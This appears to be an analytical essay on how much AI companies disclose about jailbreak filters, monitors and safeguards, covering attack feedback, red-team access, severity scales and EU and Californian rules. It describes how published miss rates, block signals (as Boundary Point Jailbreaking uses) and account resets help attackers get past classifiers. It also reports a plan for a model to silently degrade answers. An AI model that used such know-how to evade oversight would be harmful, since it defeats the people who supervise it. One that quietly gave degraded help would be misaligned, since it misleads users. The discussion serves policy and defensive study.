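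The more detailed a published failure rate is, the more it helps attackers. When Hackett and colleagues tested Meta's Prompt Guard, it missed 70% of injections after character changes but only 3% after word changes. An attacker who picked one of the two types of change at random would succeed about 37% of the time on the first try, while one who had seen these figures would succeed 70% of the time. Against a chatbot, the figures save the attacker only a query or two, because the attacker can try both types. They help much more against an AI agent that the attacker can reach only once. The hypothetical company could publish the overall rate immediately and the breakdown after retraining.

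Explaining why a prompt was blocked helps users, but it also gives attackers feedback that speeds up their attacks. A message that names one of four forbidden topics can carry at most two bits of information, and in practice almost none, because attackers already know what they asked about. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimal places can carry almost ten bits. Naming the topic therefore gives a confused user most of the help an explanation can offer while weakening security very little.

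Monitoring rules come closest to the kind of secret Kerckhoffs wanted. An attacker can discover a fixed limit on flags by losing a few accounts, but it's much harder to discover how the company links accounts. If the company closes 50 accounts on the same day, it could have linked them by a shared payment card, similar prompts or the times they were active. The company can also change these methods within days, without retraining a classifier. But monitoring rules are not a true key, because an attacker can guess the likely methods and take precautions against all of them.

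### What companies publish now

Anthropic's decisions are similar to those in the table. Its papers on Constitutional Classifiers give the architecture, an example constitution and test results, but not the weights or thresholds.

The list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow also includes a category of low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic says the classifiers block a large fraction of these requests as part of their safety margin, so a security worker whose scan request is blocked can tell that the block was probably a false alarm. Anthropic names its other layers of protection, including access controls and offline monitoring, and warns that the classifiers' behaviour may change.

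Publishing changes to a filter helps both users and attackers. In August 2026 Anthropic announced an update that, in its tests, made Fable 5 switch to a weaker model about 85% less often after a biology question. Biologists who had given up on the model learned that it was worth trying again. Attackers learned that the filter now let more biology questions through, but they could have discovered this by resending old prompts.

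Developers also describe safeguards in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the two are the same model with different safeguards. Attackers can learn from this how capable the model behind Fable's filters is, but customers and governments can also judge how much depends on those filters.

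OpenAI also names its layers in an account of the work that led to GPT-6 Astra: the model's refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to detect cyber abuse, and it has since improved how the safeguards handle information from several conversations. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the model's refusals, so they don't show how often an attacker would also get past the classifiers.

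In the system card for Astra, OpenAI bases the claim of greater robustness on offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. It also discloses that it trained the model to adjust its behaviour for users flagged as potentially high-risk. An attacker who knows this might start again with a new account after a few failures, but would still have to work out what triggers the flag. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a separate model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, so the company sometimes documents a filter as a product in its own right.

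Google has published research on the probes it uses in Gemini and on its tests of defences against prompt injection. But it sells its Model Armor filter as a closed service. Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor and three other filters, and could describe the design of only the other three.

Meta and OpenAI also release some filters for anyone to download, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. An operator who uses gpt-oss-safeguard could keep its written policy secret. The policy is short and easy to replace, but keeping it secret gives little protection because most policies against weapons requests will be similar. An attacker can write a plausible policy and practise attacks on the downloaded model.

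### A safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it also tried hiding whether a safeguard had acted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how the cybersecurity and biology filters notified users when they triggered. Another safeguard, meant to stop people from using the model to develop competing AI systems, did not notify them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic planned to subtly degrade the model's answers when this safeguard triggered.

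Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a system card that ran to 319 pages, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Researchers protested immediately. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". Anthropic revised its description of the safeguard on 11 June, two days after the launch, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. In the new version, the safeguard switches these requests to an Opus model, as Anthropic's other safeguards do.

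Hiding the verdict has a security advantage. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) relies on seeing whether the service flags each query, and a silently weakened answer doesn't reveal this. An expert attacker might still notice the drop in quality, but judging thousands of answers would take far more work than counting blocked queries.

The disadvantage is that honest users can't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. A student who asks for help with a training program might rely on bad code for weeks and wouldn't know to appeal or use another model. Publishing the policy didn't solve this problem, because users learned that the safeguard existed but not when it had affected them.

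### Telling chosen testers everything

A company can keep a detail from the public and still have outsiders examine it. Nasr and colleagues advise AI companies to use human red-teamers and give them details of every defence in the system. They advise academic researchers to attack their own defences by hand, then release the code and an easy way for other people to attack them.

Government institutes already do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes the collaboration as ongoing, so the testers can examine repairs as well as the original filter. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic promised to work more closely with the US government on pre-release testing and information sharing.

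Bug bounties involve more people but usually give them less information. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty received a description of the architecture but not the weights. This is sensible because each additional person who knows a secret might leak it. If each tester has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten testers and 87% with 200. A company could give the weights to one or two institutes that work on the company's computers, and a written description to everyone in the bounty.

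The company could also test how much a filter depends on secrecy by giving several teams only the published material and several others one further detail, such as the training data. Suppose the first teams need 300 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. If the others need 280, the company gains little by hiding the detail. If they need 60, secrecy provides most of the delay, and the company should both protect the detail and improve the filter. Nasr and colleagues made this kind of comparison for MELON with an automated attacker. A test with human attackers would need many teams to separate the effect of the information from differences in skill.

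Even well-informed testers can miss attacks. They have limited time, and the company may choose testers it expects to be lenient. Testers who depend on the company for future work may also hesitate to publish embarrassing results. Testers therefore need to be free to publish what they find, at least after a delay.

### Disclosing a weakness

With ordinary software, researchers usually report a flaw to the developer and publish the details once a repair is available. This works less well for filters, because some weaknesses, such as those BPJ exploits, can't be fixed with one repair. The UK AI Security Institute described BPJ as a general method for improving attacks and warned that better classifiers alone might not stop it, so waiting for a complete repair could have meant never publishing.

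The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI first, then published the results and the general idea without the code or attack strings. Other developers could learn that filters which judge each exchange separately were vulnerable, but an attacker still had to do difficult research to copy the result.

Nasr and colleagues published more, including examples of successful attacks. They acknowledged that people could misuse their automated attack, but argued that withholding it would be more dangerous because developers would keep trusting weak defences. The two choices are consistent if the risks differ. Most of the 12 defences came from research papers, whereas BPJ worked against live services and produced answers about biological misuse.

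The right amount of disclosure depends on how serious a weakness is, and the dispute over Fable 5 showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four measures:

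- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a fix is unlikely soon or if the jailbreak would be more dangerous combined with another.

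Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find this flaw before anyone else did. The same result would score zero today because every scanner can detect the flaw.

This rule would probably have favoured Anthropic in the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic's account of what weaker models could do implies that the demonstrated capability gain was close to zero. But the government could have replied that the demonstration didn't show everything the technique could do. The scale gives the two sides a clearer question to argue about, but they would still need to agree on what to test.

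Anthropic's definition of discoverability is harder to justify. A technique can score zero because a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, even though someone else may have found it independently. A low score could also become a reason to delay a repair, and an attacker might find the technique in the meantime.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar scale in June 2026 but wanted the government to apply it. Three of its measures largely match Anthropic's: *unlocks* is how dangerous the resulting help is, *universality* is how many requests the jailbreak works on, and *diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, *depth*, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in longer conversations and long tasks done by AI agents.

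In its discussion of diffusion, CNAS distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a prompt that anyone can copy. The UK institute's decision on BPJ follows the same distinction.

CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. They would:

1. receive reports of new jailbreaks
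2. reproduce each attack and variants of it
3. test whether it works on other companies' models
4. judge its severity and share the findings within the government
5. authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk.

The two agencies would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Responses would range from a simple repair to identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access.

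Testing a jailbreak on other models would be useful, because a researcher who reports a weakness to one company may not know that others share it. But the proposal sets no deadline for disclosure, so an agency worried about blame could keep a weakness confidential for a long time, and developers outside the process would remain unaware of it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a law enacted in September 2025, now affect what developers publish about safeguards. Companies can sign the code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, or show compliance by other means. The European Commission's power to enforce the rules underlying the code began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

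The table compares them, using the text of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu and the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Signatories with models that pose systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
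| What the public receives | Where necessary to assess or reduce these risks, a summary of the company's safety framework and model report, with a high-level description of safeguards | From the larger developers, a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| What the company may remove | Details that would make safeguards less effective, and sensitive commercial information | Details whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws |
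| Whether it must explain removals | The measure on publication doesn't require it | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| What happens to the full version | The EU's AI Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on the market | The company must keep the removed information for five years |

Neither set of rules requires a company to publish its filter's weights, thresholds or training data, and both would allow most of the decisions in the hypothetical example. They don't apply to a company that makes only a small prompt filter, so they don't cover many products sold to stop prompt injection.

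Under the EU code, the regulator gets much more information than the public does. A company's model report has to describe every safeguard, how it withstands attacks such as jailbreaks, and its limitations. The company can leave out information only if national security laws require it to. It must also give the AI Office a more detailed description of the safeguards on request.

The code also provides for informed testing. Signatories normally have to let qualified independent evaluators test their models, and where appropriate give them activations, training data and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators could compare that version with the protected one to see how much the safeguards contribute. The code's suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 business days.

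Separate rules cover independent evaluators who study a model after its release. If they follow the company's disclosure procedure and meet other conditions, the company can't retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of their findings. It can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk, and a universal jailbreak with no fix could easily qualify.

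### Can redaction hide a weak filter?

The obvious objection to selective publication is that the company decides what is too dangerous to reveal. Disclosing that a filter misses most requests in a certain language would help attackers, but also embarrass the company. Outsiders who see only that something was removed can't tell which reason mattered more. Both sets of rules also let companies remove details for commercial reasons unrelated to attackers.

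SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring companies to describe and justify what they remove. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But a company could describe only its strongest tests without saying anything false, and a court might have to decide whether the omission was misleading. The EU's approach depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to recognise a weak filter from its description.

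Outsiders can judge a filter without knowing its details if they know how it performed against attackers who knew them. A company could publish, for example, "Three independent teams with the weights and training data each spent 200 hours attacking the filter, and one found a universal jailbreak after 140 hours." This doesn't reveal how to build an attack, but it is much more informative than a success rate on a fixed set of old jailbreaks. The company should also report what counted as success and how many harmless prompts the filter blocked, since a filter that blocks nearly everything would do well in such a test.

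Publishing a bad result would tell attackers that the filter is weak. For a public chatbot, they could probably find this out for a few hundred dollars or less, as FAR.AI did with the weaker models on its leaderboard. Customers and regulators are less likely to run their own attacks, so keeping the overall result secret would mislead them more than it would hinder attackers.

A company with a weak filter may not commission such a test. Voluntary publication can't prevent this, but if competitors publish comparable results, customers can ask why the company has none. A regulator could choose the testers itself and require the company to publish their overall findings, while letting it keep the weights and the details of any unrepaired weakness confidential.
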